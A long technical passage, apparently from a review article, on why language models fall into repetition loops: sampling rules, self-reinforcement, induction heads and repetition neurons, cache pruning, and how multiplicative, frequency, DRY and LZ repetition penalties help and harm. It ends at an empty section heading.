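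At high values of τ, typical sampling is nearly the same as nucleus sampling. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that both ruled out 8.8% of human tokens at a threshold of 0.9 and 4.7% at 0.95, so good results there are little evidence for the theory behind typical sampling. The two rules differ at low values. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that almost every other truncation rule keeps an unbroken run of tokens from the top of the ranking, but typical sampling with τ = 0.2 left out the top token at 8.8% of the steps they recorded. At that setting it also ruled out 54.9% of the tokens that human writers had used, although the rule is supposed to describe how people write. Its MAUVE score for stories fell to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for pure sampling, and its lead of 0.02 in the human ratings was no larger than the standard error.

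Meister and colleagues had some direct evidence from human text. They measured each word's surprisal minus the entropy at that point, and the differences clustered around zero. But any model with accurate probabilities would give an average near zero, because entropy is the expected surprisal. That average therefore doesn't show that writers avoid words with unusually high or low surprisal.

The coin shows how far the token-by-token rule can stray from typical sequences. The entropy of a flip is 0.67, which is closer to the surprisal of heads (0.51) than to that of tails (0.92). With τ = 0.2, typical sampling therefore produces heads every time, the same loop as greedy decoding.

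Something similar happens in text that has already begun to loop. The repeated token has low surprisal, but the entropy of the model's prediction is also low, so the token counts as typical and can still be sampled. In the test with corrupted biographies, 56% of GPT-2 Large's continuations kept repeating under typical sampling, compared with 47% under nucleus sampling. Hewitt and colleagues thought the gap was probably due to typical sampling's stricter threshold, 0.92 instead of 0.95, but typical sampling was clearly no better at escaping repetition.

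Controlling surprisal also doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a rule that keeps adjusting its cutoff to hold average surprisal at a chosen target. In the story test, this rule had a REP of 0.34, about the same as top-k. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a decoding method designed to produce bad text with the same perplexity as human text.

Sampling rules with quite different rationales often perform about equally well, so performance is a poor guide to which rationale is right. Min-p, which keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability, at first appeared to beat other rules. Khanbayov and Kurban note that this advantage disappeared when other researchers tuned every rule the same amount.

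### Low thresholds and long texts

Too much truncation also brings loops back. With *p* = 0.5, the nucleus in the song-lyrics example contains only "Spanish", and nucleus sampling becomes greedy decoding. In the tests on GPT-2 Large, lowering the temperature to 0.7 while keeping a 40-token cutoff raised the share of repetitive passages from 0.78% to 8.86%. *Repetitions are not all alike* reports that the share of repetitions stayed near 100% with *p* below 0.5. When the loops arose from ordinary text, nucleus sampling mostly changed which words the model repeated and had little effect on how much it repeated.

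Repetition depends on the model as well as the decoding rule. Ding and colleagues tried three sampling rules on Qwen3-8B, and it repeated itself heavily under all of them. By contrast, *LZ Penalty* reports that recent leading chat models can largely do without a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding, and attributes this to improvements in training.

Length is a more basic limit on the 2019 result. *Mirostat* found that with a low *k* or *p* the text became increasingly predictable as it went on, a decline it calls the boredom trap. Even if the risk of entering a loop stays constant, longer texts are more likely to end up in one. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each token and that a loop never ends. About 2% of texts will be looping after 200 tokens, and 63% after 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the figures are 0.2% and 10%. The tests on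 GPT-2 Large could not have distinguished a rate of 0.2% from human text, because 0.28% of human passages counted as repetitive. Models now often write far more than 200 tokens, and Khanbayov and Kurban allowed up to 32,768 for a single competition math problem.

The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that loops never end. If the model left each loop after a few copies, a 10,000-token text might repeat itself briefly and then continue normally.

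## Why does a loop keep going once it has begun?

Loops tend to last because each copy of a passage makes another copy more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the results to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. At every position they recorded the probability of the token that would continue the repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone.

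One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. The rise was faster for sentences that were already likely, but it also occurred with random strings. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it produces likely sentences and always takes the most probable continuation.

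The model didn't generate any of this text, so the decoding rule can't explain the rise, which is in the learned probabilities.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in models with up to 65 billion parameters. As they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the final "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. When they kept only two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced the others in every copy, the probability of the second fixed token still rose, to about 0.4 if the two were adjacent and 0.2 if they were further apart. This may be how structural loops continue, since each repetition of a phrase like "was named to" can make the next more likely even as the names and dates around it change.

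Self-reinforcement was stronger in larger models, which is surprising because larger models loop less. Perhaps they enter loops less often but are less likely to leave one once it starts. The three Pythia models in *Repetitions are not all alike* fit this pattern. The probability of repeating rose more sharply in the larger models. However, the share of ordinary text openings that led to a loop under greedy decoding fell from 99% with 70 million parameters to 83% with 6.9 billion.

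How long a loop lasts under pure sampling depends on where the probability of each repeated token levels off. Suppose the repeated sentence has ten tokens. If each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of completing another copy is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the model produces nine more copies on average before the loop ends. If each has a probability of 0.999, it produces about 99. Under greedy decoding, the loop never ends in either case.

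Repetition does not always reinforce itself. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word. They linked this drift to attention sinks, the unusually large share of attention that models give to the first token. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating a claim in the prompt changes a model's answer only in some cases, and that the effect levels off as repetitions increase.

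### Can the rise be correct?

Only 0.02% of sentences in Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia collection repeat the sentence before them. They suggested that the model had learned a shortcut of copying from its context, and they designed a training method, DITTO, to discourage it. But we can't judge from the overall rate of repetition whether the model is wrong to continue a loop. That depends on how often a sentence that has already been repeated is repeated again, and this rate can be very high even if repeats are rare.

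Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is a loop, such as a faulty log file, in which each sentence repeats the previous one with probability 0.99. In all other documents the probability is 0.001. After one repeat, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the document is a loop as

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.099,

which is a probability of about 9%. Another repeat multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, and brings them to about 98 to 1. The table gives the resulting chance that the next sentence is also a repeat, with a second column for a world in which loops are 100 times rarer.

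| Repeats so far | If 1 document in 10,000 is a loop | If 1 in 1,000,000 is a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98% | 49% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

So even a perfect predictor's probabilities would climb steeply and then level off, much like those Xu and colleagues measured. Making loops 100 times rarer would delay the climb by only about one copy. If ordinary documents repeated sentences only 0.02% of the time, a single repeat would raise the chance of another to about 33%, because the rarer repeats are in ordinary documents, the more strongly a repeat suggests that the document is unusual.

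Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. They concluded that models learn self-reinforcement by fitting their training text, which would make the rise a real feature of language rather than a mistake. The evidence is partial because they counted single words anywhere in the passage rather than consecutive sentences. Some of the increase may also come from words like "the", which reach high counts because they are always common.

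For very long loops, there may be no correct answer to compare the model's predictions with. Wikipedia articles presumably never repeat a sentence 100 times in a row, so Xu and colleagues' model had to extrapolate from shorter repetitions, such as names and stock phrases.

Correct predictions can keep a loop going once something else has started it. In training, the context is human text, so a repeat is good evidence about how the document continues. In generation, the repeat might come from greedy decoding instead, but the network computes the same probabilities either way. Pure sampling from a perfect predictor would not produce excess loops, so they require either a decoding rule or an error in the learned probabilities that produces the first copies too often.

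### How a network copies

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process each position separately.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can together continue a repeated sequence. Take the text "We're going to crash. We're going". The head in the earlier layer adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "to" records that "going" came just before. At the second "going", the head in the later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position that records "going" as its predecessor and raises the logit for the token there, "to". After the model writes "to", the same procedure raises the logit for "crash". The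 procedure matches tokens regardless of their meaning, so it also works on random strings.

The way heads divide their attention might explain why the probability rises with each copy and then levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tokens of ordinary text are followed by copies of a ten-token sentence, and that a head gives the matching token in each copy 50 times as much weight as any other token. With one copy, the matching token gets 50/(50 + 9 + 100), or 31%, of the head's attention. With two copies, the matching tokens get 46%. As more copies are added, their combined share approaches 50/59, or 85%, because each copy also adds nine tokens that don't match. Real networks combine many heads, so this is only a rough picture.

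Olsson and colleagues mainly studied in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in the context to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is causal evidence. For large models they had mostly correlations, such as induction heads forming in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. None of this directly tests whether induction heads sustain loops.

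Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons, mostly in the last layer and the middle layers, became much more active. This is only a correlation, because those neurons could be responding to the repetition without causing it.

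Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and had more effect than switching off random neurons. Making them more active caused normal texts to become repetitive. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, as if the neurons had switched on copying in general rather than a particular phrase. The neurons therefore help cause repetition, but most loops continued without them. Activating random neurons also caused a lot of repetition, which suggests that almost any large disturbance can start a loop.

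Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activity into many patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team strengthened the features one by one and labelled those that made the output highly repetitive "repetition features". Strengthening all the repetition features in one layer of GPT-2 Small raised the model's repetition score on list questions from 0.37 to 0.72, while strengthening the same number of other features left it at 0.37.

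This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features were selected for having that effect. Switching them off is a better test. Doing so lowered the score on list questions to 0.19, but on ordinary factual questions, where the model repeated itself less, the score only fell from 0.18 to 0.17.

### The same loop can have different causes

*Repetitions are not all alike* presents evidence that repetition has at least two mechanisms, so the heads, neurons and features may not all be parts of one. Mahaut and Franzon collected openings of ordinary text that led Pythia-1.4B to loop under greedy decoding. They then made a second set of prompts that contained the looping passage twice. The model produced the same repeated text from both sets.

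After the ordinary openings, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle, whereas after the copied passages the probability started low and rose steeply around the second cycle. Two attention heads promoted the loop in both cases, but after ordinary openings they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the repeated tokens. Other heads promoted the loop in only one of the two cases, and after copied passages some heads increasingly counteracted it.

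Part of the difference in probability comes from the study's design, since Mahaut and Franzon chose ordinary openings that led to loops. The evidence about heads is also correlational, because the researchers worked out which token each head favoured but did not remove any heads to see whether the loop stopped. Still, the delay suggests that something about the topic or phrasing may produce the first copies, and that the copying heads may take over once there is something to copy. If so, starting a loop and continuing it would have partly different causes inside the network.

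### What happened when researchers edited neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues edited one neuron in the smallest Gemma 4 model, which removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs they had used to choose the edit. On 96 outputs from new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, the edit removed five of the six loops but introduced three new ones, leaving four. The edit therefore seems to explain loops much less completely than the first result suggested.

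The selected edits for the four Gemma 4 models did better overall, reducing loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new outputs. The 26B model routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so its selected edit switched off experts instead of neurons. As a control, each model also received five random edits of the same kind and size. How the selected edits compared with the random ones sometimes depended on whether the model was set to write out its reasoning before answering.

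| Gemma 4 model | Selected edit | Loops in 96 new outputs | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | Only with reasoning on |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 → 6 | No |

The results for E4B are the best evidence that particular neurons matter, but even they don't identify a fixed loop circuit. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked the neurons by their contribution to different loops from the same prompt, the rankings barely correlated (0.06 on average for E4B and 0.12 for 31B). In E2B, switching off the three neurons that contributed most still left 4 of the 13 loops, which settled on different constellations in different runs, so other neurons can apparently sustain loops too.

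Stopping a loop also doesn't give the model anything better to write. The two-neuron edit made E2B's lists less complete. On prompts with a known full list, the share of correct items fell from 80% to 70%. In Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 outputs, but 54 of them still ran to the length limit. When the two larger Gemma models had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to write in, they often replaced exact repetition with endless attempts to correct themselves.

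### Removing the copies from the context

If self-reinforcement keeps a loop going, then removing the copies from the context should end it, even with the same weights and decoding rule. *LoopGuard* comes close to testing this. Transformers cache the results of processing earlier tokens so that attention heads can reuse them. LoopGuard checks for text that is repetitive, easy to compress and highly predictable. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated passage from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, along with a small sample of the older text and some recent tokens that are not part of the loop.

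Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, looped on 93.5% to 100% of prompts designed to cause loops. LoopGuard reduced the rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%, with decoding still greedy. Constantly removing parts of the cache left loops in 79.8% of outputs. This is strong causal evidence that, at least in these models, loops need the repeated text in order to persist.

*LoopGuard* gives a more specific explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. The paper attributes the loops to attention heads that lock onto the end of the text, and argues that reusing the cache reinforces them. But deleting the copies hides them from the entire network, so the experiment does not show which heads matter. Reusing a complete cache gives the same attention as recomputing everything from the text, so reuse cannot cause a loop by itself. Reuse could matter when memory is short and the program has to discard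 part of the cache. One storage rule that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention raised Qwen's loop rate on one set of prompts from 93.5% to 99.8%, probably because it kept the copies and discarded other text.

LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per output on average. Either the first deletion often failed to end the loop, or the model soon started another one. The second possibility would mean that the method mostly stops loops that have already begun, without removing what causes them to start.

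### Copying is also how models learn from their context

Models need the copying machinery, so researchers cannot simply remove it. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model has to identify what they have in common and continue the pattern. Yan and colleagues showed that LLaMA-65B learns to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D largely from the repeated option letters and the repeated word "Answer". Hiding the content of the example questions made no difference, but changing the repeated labels did. The same tendency can cause mistakes. After a series of examples that all had the answer "True", the model also answered "True" when asked whether a report of falling revenue was positive.

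Olsson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once a model had developed induction heads, it became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports how removing these parts affects both looping and pattern recognition. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of a pattern, such as "XHXH" as opposed to "ZEWF", and asked it to classify new ones. Removing the 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced loops in ordinary text, but it also lowered the share of patterns the model recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the last layers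 reduced loops by up to 40% and lowered recognition by 38 to 68 points.

Removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers worked much better. It also reduced loops, but recognition fell by only 2 to 7 points and translation quality barely changed. So loops and in-context learning share some but not all of their mechanisms, and a remedy may be able to affect one more than the other.

The role of induction heads in particular remains uncertain. In the same experiment, removing random heads also reduced loops to some extent, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads made repetition increase again. A LessWrong post reports that removing induction heads from GPT-2 Small and Medium increased local repetition. I would guess that the increase came from general damage to the model, which Hiraoka and Inui's experiment with random neurons suggests can also cause repetition.

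Large models can also copy excessively. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2, working on maths problems inside very long prompts, copied much more of the prompt into its reasoning when it got the answer wrong. This is only a correlation, and harder problems might cause both the copying and the errors.

A model has to copy some things and not others, often in the same line. In a numbered list of the 88 constellations, the format should repeat 88 times and each name should appear once. When Gemma 4 got stuck repeating "Volans", it was still copying the format correctly.

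## What do repetition penalties fix, and what do they leave in place?

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that would repeat earlier text. It acts after the network computes the logits and before the decoding rule picks a token, so it doesn't change the probabilities the model learned. In the table, *z* is the logit of a candidate next token.

| Penalty | New logit | Applies when |
|---|---|---|
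| Multiplicative | z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if z is negative | The token has already appeared |
| Presence | z − β | The token has already appeared |
| Frequency | z − α × (number of appearances) | The token has already appeared |
| N-gram blocking | −∞ | The token would complete a run of *n* tokens that has already appeared |
| DRY | z − λ × b^(m − a) | The token would extend a repeat of *m* tokens, where *m* is at least *a* |
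| LZ | z + α × (change in compressed length) | Always |

### Penalties on single tokens

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) proposed the multiplicative penalty to get the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes returns a wrong answer. The paper recommended greedy decoding with the penalty θ set to about 1.2, and noted that this works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

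Presence and frequency penalties, which OpenAI's *Advanced usage* lists as options in the company's API, subtract from a token's logit. Subtracting *d* divides the token's odds against unpenalised tokens by e^*d*, so a presence penalty of 2 divides them by about 7. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for compressed versions of that model and warns that higher values may make it mix languages, presumably because foreign words have not yet appeared in the text and so are not penalised.

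Frequency penalties do badly in long texts. With α = 0.3, a full stop that has appeared 200 times loses 60 from its logit, which effectively bans it. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tried this setting with greedy decoding on QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before answering. The model repeated one token until the penalty on it became too large, then did the same with another. Strong multiplicative penalties also backfired. With θ = 1.5, up to 45% of another reasoning model's answers to a set of science questions degenerated into repetition.

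### A penalty with an arbitrary zero point

The formula in *CTRL* divided the logit of every token already used by θ. Dividing a negative logit moves it closer to zero, which makes the token more likely. Hugging Face corrected this in its widely used model library in 2019 by multiplying negative logits by θ instead. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the corrected rule still has a serious flaw because it treats zero as a meaningful boundary.

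Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the softmax, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Training therefore does not determine where zero falls. In the song-lyrics example, "Spanish" is the only one of the four candidates that has already appeared. Without a penalty its probability is 0.50 whatever the constant. With θ = 1.3 the result depends heavily on the constant:

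| Constant added to all logits | Logit of "Spanish" | After the penalty | Probability of "Spanish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2.70 | −3.51 | 0.31 |
| −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.37 |
| +5 | 7.30 | 5.62 | 0.16 |

Hollows ran five models twice with greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Depending on the model, the two outputs differed at 58% to 96% of positions. Most of these differences follow from an early disagreement, because two texts rarely match again once one token differs. With a presence penalty, the two outputs were identical. Even without the added shifts, the share of previously used tokens with positive logits was 17% in the smallest GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same θ is effectively a different penalty in each.

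The multiplicative penalty can also ruin text that has to repeat. JSON, a common format for data records, needs the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on writing JSON in 200 specified layouts, and 97% of the outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% with θ = 1.1, and 23% with θ = 1.3. The formula explains the sudden drop. A penalised token with a positive logit *z* falls behind an unpenalised runner-up if its lead before the penalty is less than *z* × (1 − 1/θ). This model's top token had a median logit of 24.8. To stay ahead, a bracket with that logit must be about 10 times as likely as the runner-up before the penalty at θ = 1.1, and about 300 times as likely at θ = 1.3.

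Converting the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty removes the arbitrary zero. The penalty then raises a used token's probability to the power θ and rescales the results. This does little to a token that is nearly certain, as tokens in a loop tend to be. A probability of 0.99 raised to the power 1.3 is 0.987. If the runner-up has a probability of 0.005, greedy decoding would choose it only if θ exceeded 527. In the loops that Hollows examined in GPT-2, θ would have had to be in the thousands.

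### Penalties on repeated sequences

A single reused word is rarely a sign of a loop, so other penalties target repeated sequences. N-gram blocking with *n* = 4 forbids any run of four tokens from occurring twice. If words count as tokens, a model that has written "We're going to crash" can write "We're going to" again but can't follow it with "crash". This makes long exact loops impossible, but also forbids repeating any name or phrase of four or more tokens.

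DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", lowers the score of any token that would extend a repeat. The penalty is λ × *b*^(*n* − *a*), where *n* is the number of tokens already repeated, and the usual settings are λ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. If a model keeps writing "We're going to crash." and each word and full stop is one token, three tokens have been repeated just before the second "crash", so the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4. Before the third "crash", the repeat is eight tokens long and the penalty is 23, which divides the odds of "crash" by about ten billion.

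In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who invented DRY, and four colleagues measured how often a chosen token extended an earlier run of at least four tokens. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this happened at 12.4% of steps with no penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty, 6.5% with DRY and 4.3% with n-gram blocking. A control that altered random tokens as often as DRY acted left the rate at 12.1%, so random disturbance alone does not explain DRY's reduction. N-gram blocking reduced repetition the most, but on Llama-3-70B it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%, whereas accuracy with DRY was 92.0%.

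These tests are less informative about severe loops because the main comparison used pure sampling, under which a loop may end by itself, and outputs of at most 256 tokens, which leave little time for a loop to develop.

The LZ penalty that Ginart and colleagues propose comes from file compression. A compressor in the LZ77 family replaces repeated text with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repeated text takes up less space. The penalty estimates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text and raises the logits of tokens that add more. If *A* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the adjustment before scaling is

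- log A for a token absent from the last 512 tokens,
- log δ for a token that occurred δ tokens ago but does not extend the current match, and
- log(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l × d)) − 1 for a token that extends a match of *l* tokens located *d* tokens back.

The logarithms are to base 2. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the last 10 tokens match a passage 50 tokens back. The token that continues the match gets −0.9 and a new token gets +17. Multiplying by the recommended strength of 0.15 turns these into −0.13 and +2.5, so the odds of continuing the match rather than choosing the new token fall by a factor of about 15.

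Ginart and colleagues tested it on two reasoning models with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. It almost eliminated degenerate repetition, even with greedy decoding, and did not reduce accuracy. The best multiplicative penalties still left repetition rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures. The researchers counted a failure only when a passage occurred at least 20 times and another model judged it a malfunction, so they might have missed shorter loops.

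### When a loop becomes impossible to leave

Chen and Wang worked out how long a loop should last under any decoding rule. If the text repeats a unit of *L* tokens, its continuation is known in advance for as long as the loop lasts. One pass through the network therefore gives the probability of every token in it. After *n* copies, the probability of completing another is

Q(n) = q(n, 1) × q(n, 2) × … × q(n, L),

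where each *q* is the probability that the decoding rule picks the loop's next token. The probability of at least *m* more copies after *k* is then

Q(k) × Q(k + 1) × … × Q(k + m − 1).

If a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and every token has a learned probability of 0.95, pure sampling produces one more copy with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and ten more copies with probability of about 0.6%. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, each of these tokens fills the nucleus by itself, so the loop never ends.

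Nucleus sampling with a threshold above one half locks a position exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, the nucleus must include at least one other token. Pure sampling never locks, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Greedy decoding locks as soon as the loop token is the most likely one, and min-p with a ratio of 0.1 locks when the loop token is more than ten times as likely as the runner-up. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying a nucleus threshold of 0.9 means that a learned probability of 0.823 is enough to lock the position, which is consistent with Google's warning about low temperatures and looping.

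Chen and Wang tested how often eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reach these thresholds. They gave the models English and Chinese sentences, dialogue lines, list items and code, repeated up to 200 times. The models showed the same self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues had found in an older model. The median token exceeded the 0.9 threshold from the first repetition, but a whole copy locks only when every token in it exceeds the threshold. Half the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. After 200 repetitions, the median odds in favour of the loop token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

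### How large does a penalty have to be?

Suppose the nucleus threshold is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. A penalty of 2 divides the loop token's odds by e², or about 7.4, if the competing tokens are not penalized. The token still fills the nucleus if its original odds were at least 9 × 7.4, or about 67 to 1, which is a probability of 0.985. The penalty therefore raises the locking point from 0.9 to 0.985, but loops soon pass that too. A penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945.

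Any penalty with a fixed maximum has this weakness. A penalty that grows with each copy will eventually outweigh the loop's advantage over unused tokens, provided that advantage levels off. Frequency penalties grow this way if they count a token's appearances in the whole text, but some programs count only the last 64 tokens, which caps the penalty. The next table shows Chen and Wang's results from adding each penalty to nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. The ranges show how much the results varied across the eleven models.

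| Decoding rule | Passages still locked in the last ten repetitions |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, no penalty | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Mild multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Strong multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 0–35% |
| Frequency penalty, whole text | 0% |
| DRY | 0–2% |

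Gemma-2-2B had the lowest share of passages still locked under the presence, frequency and mild multiplicative penalties. In each of the other ten models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked.

The LZ penalty has a maximum too. At the recommended strength, it can lower a loop token's logit relative to a new token's by at most about 2.7, which would raise a locking point only from 0.9 to 0.993. Its good results therefore suggest that it mostly works early, before self-reinforcement has raised the loop token's probability that high.

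A penalty that grows with each repetition can reduce looping and still make the output less complete. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B looped to the length limit in 7 of 360 structured outputs, down from 54. But it also produced only 43% of the distinct items that the prompts asked for, down from 66%.

### The gap in DRY

DRY's penalty should grow fast enough to break any loop, but DRY makes an exception to protect formatting. It never penalises tokens containing a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and it stops counting a match when it reaches one. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY penalised necessary formatting tokens at 28.4% of steps without these sequence breakers, compared with 1.2% with them.

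Chen and Wang found that the exception also protects some loops. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, a match can never be longer than *g* − 1 tokens, however many copies there are. For stretches of at least three tokens, the largest possible penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3), which is 4.3 for six tokens and 13.1 for eight. Data records and short lines of dialogue contain many breakers, so their stretches are often short.

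One experiment isolated the effect of breakers by inserting one of them, the colon, into repeated sentences at different intervals. Of the passages that had locked under nucleus sampling, DRY left 61% locked when the colons were six tokens apart and 0.2% when they were eight apart. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none of 2,843 passages stayed locked. In ordinary generation, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on had stretches of seven tokens or fewer between breakers. DRY also seemed to divert some outputs from one loop into another. In one set of tests, the number of loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83.

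Their solution is to count copies instead of measuring how long they are. The count term finds the number of earlier places, *c*, where the same 24 tokens preceded the same candidate, ignoring breakers. When *c* is at least 2, it subtracts 0.8 × 3^(c − 2), which is 0.8 for two earlier occurrences and 21.6 for five. It can supplement DRY's length-based penalty or replace it. The table gives results for 1,800 structured outputs from five models, along with two tests of side effects. The tests are MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K, and copying tasks that asked two of the models to repeat text exactly.

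| Decoding rule | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit | Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 | Copying tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 77% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 14% |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 9% |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 43% |

The count term is very effective at ending loops, but the outputs were still far from complete. With DRY and the count term together, Qwen3-4B produced only 38% of the items the structured prompts requested, up from 34% with default settings. A few exact loops also became near-repeats. Among Qwen3-4B's outputs without an exact loop, the share in which most lines closely copied earlier ones rose from 8.9% with DRY to 12.2% when Chen and Wang added the count term.

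### Damage to useful repetition

DRY reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH-500, depending on the model and the test. A mathematical derivation repeats the same expressions from line to line, and DRY starts to penalise a repeat at its third token. On one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). Qwen3-4B got 85 MATH-500 problems wrong only when DRY was on, and on 58 of them its answer reached the length limit, a failure that repetition penalties are meant to prevent.

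Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on GSM8K, but they tested a model with 70 billion parameters, while Chen and Wang tested models with 4 and 8 billion. Weidmann and colleagues also had DRY look back only 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. When Chen and Wang tried the shorter range on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points but remained 9 below its default score. The larger model and GSM8K's easier problems probably explain most of the disagreement.

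Multiplicative penalties can break code and familiar phrases. When Lazaridis and colleagues set θ to 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. After using "writeln!" several times, the model switched to "writable!", which does not exist. It also wrote "I cannot help with thus", because the penalty had made the usual last word less likely. At θ = 1.15 the code was unaffected.

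Repetition penalties have the largest effect when the user asks for repetition. Chen and Wang set twelve such tasks, including copying a sentence five times and repeating a chorus after every verse. The DRY penalty reduced the success rate from 95% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% on Qwen3-4B. In another test, the models had to copy a fixed note into every record of a data file. Under DRY, they inserted extra spaces into the later copies, so the copies no longer matched exactly and every output failed. The penalty had made the normal next token unlikely, so the models produced a slight variation of the text instead. This can happen without a model planning to get round the penalty.

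These failures suggest that looping and correct copying have a lot in common. In both cases, a token is likely because it followed the same words earlier, and a penalty based on the text alone cannot reliably separate the two. Doan and colleagues' results with neurons in the middle layers suggest that edits inside the network may separate them better.

### Loops that last without a lock

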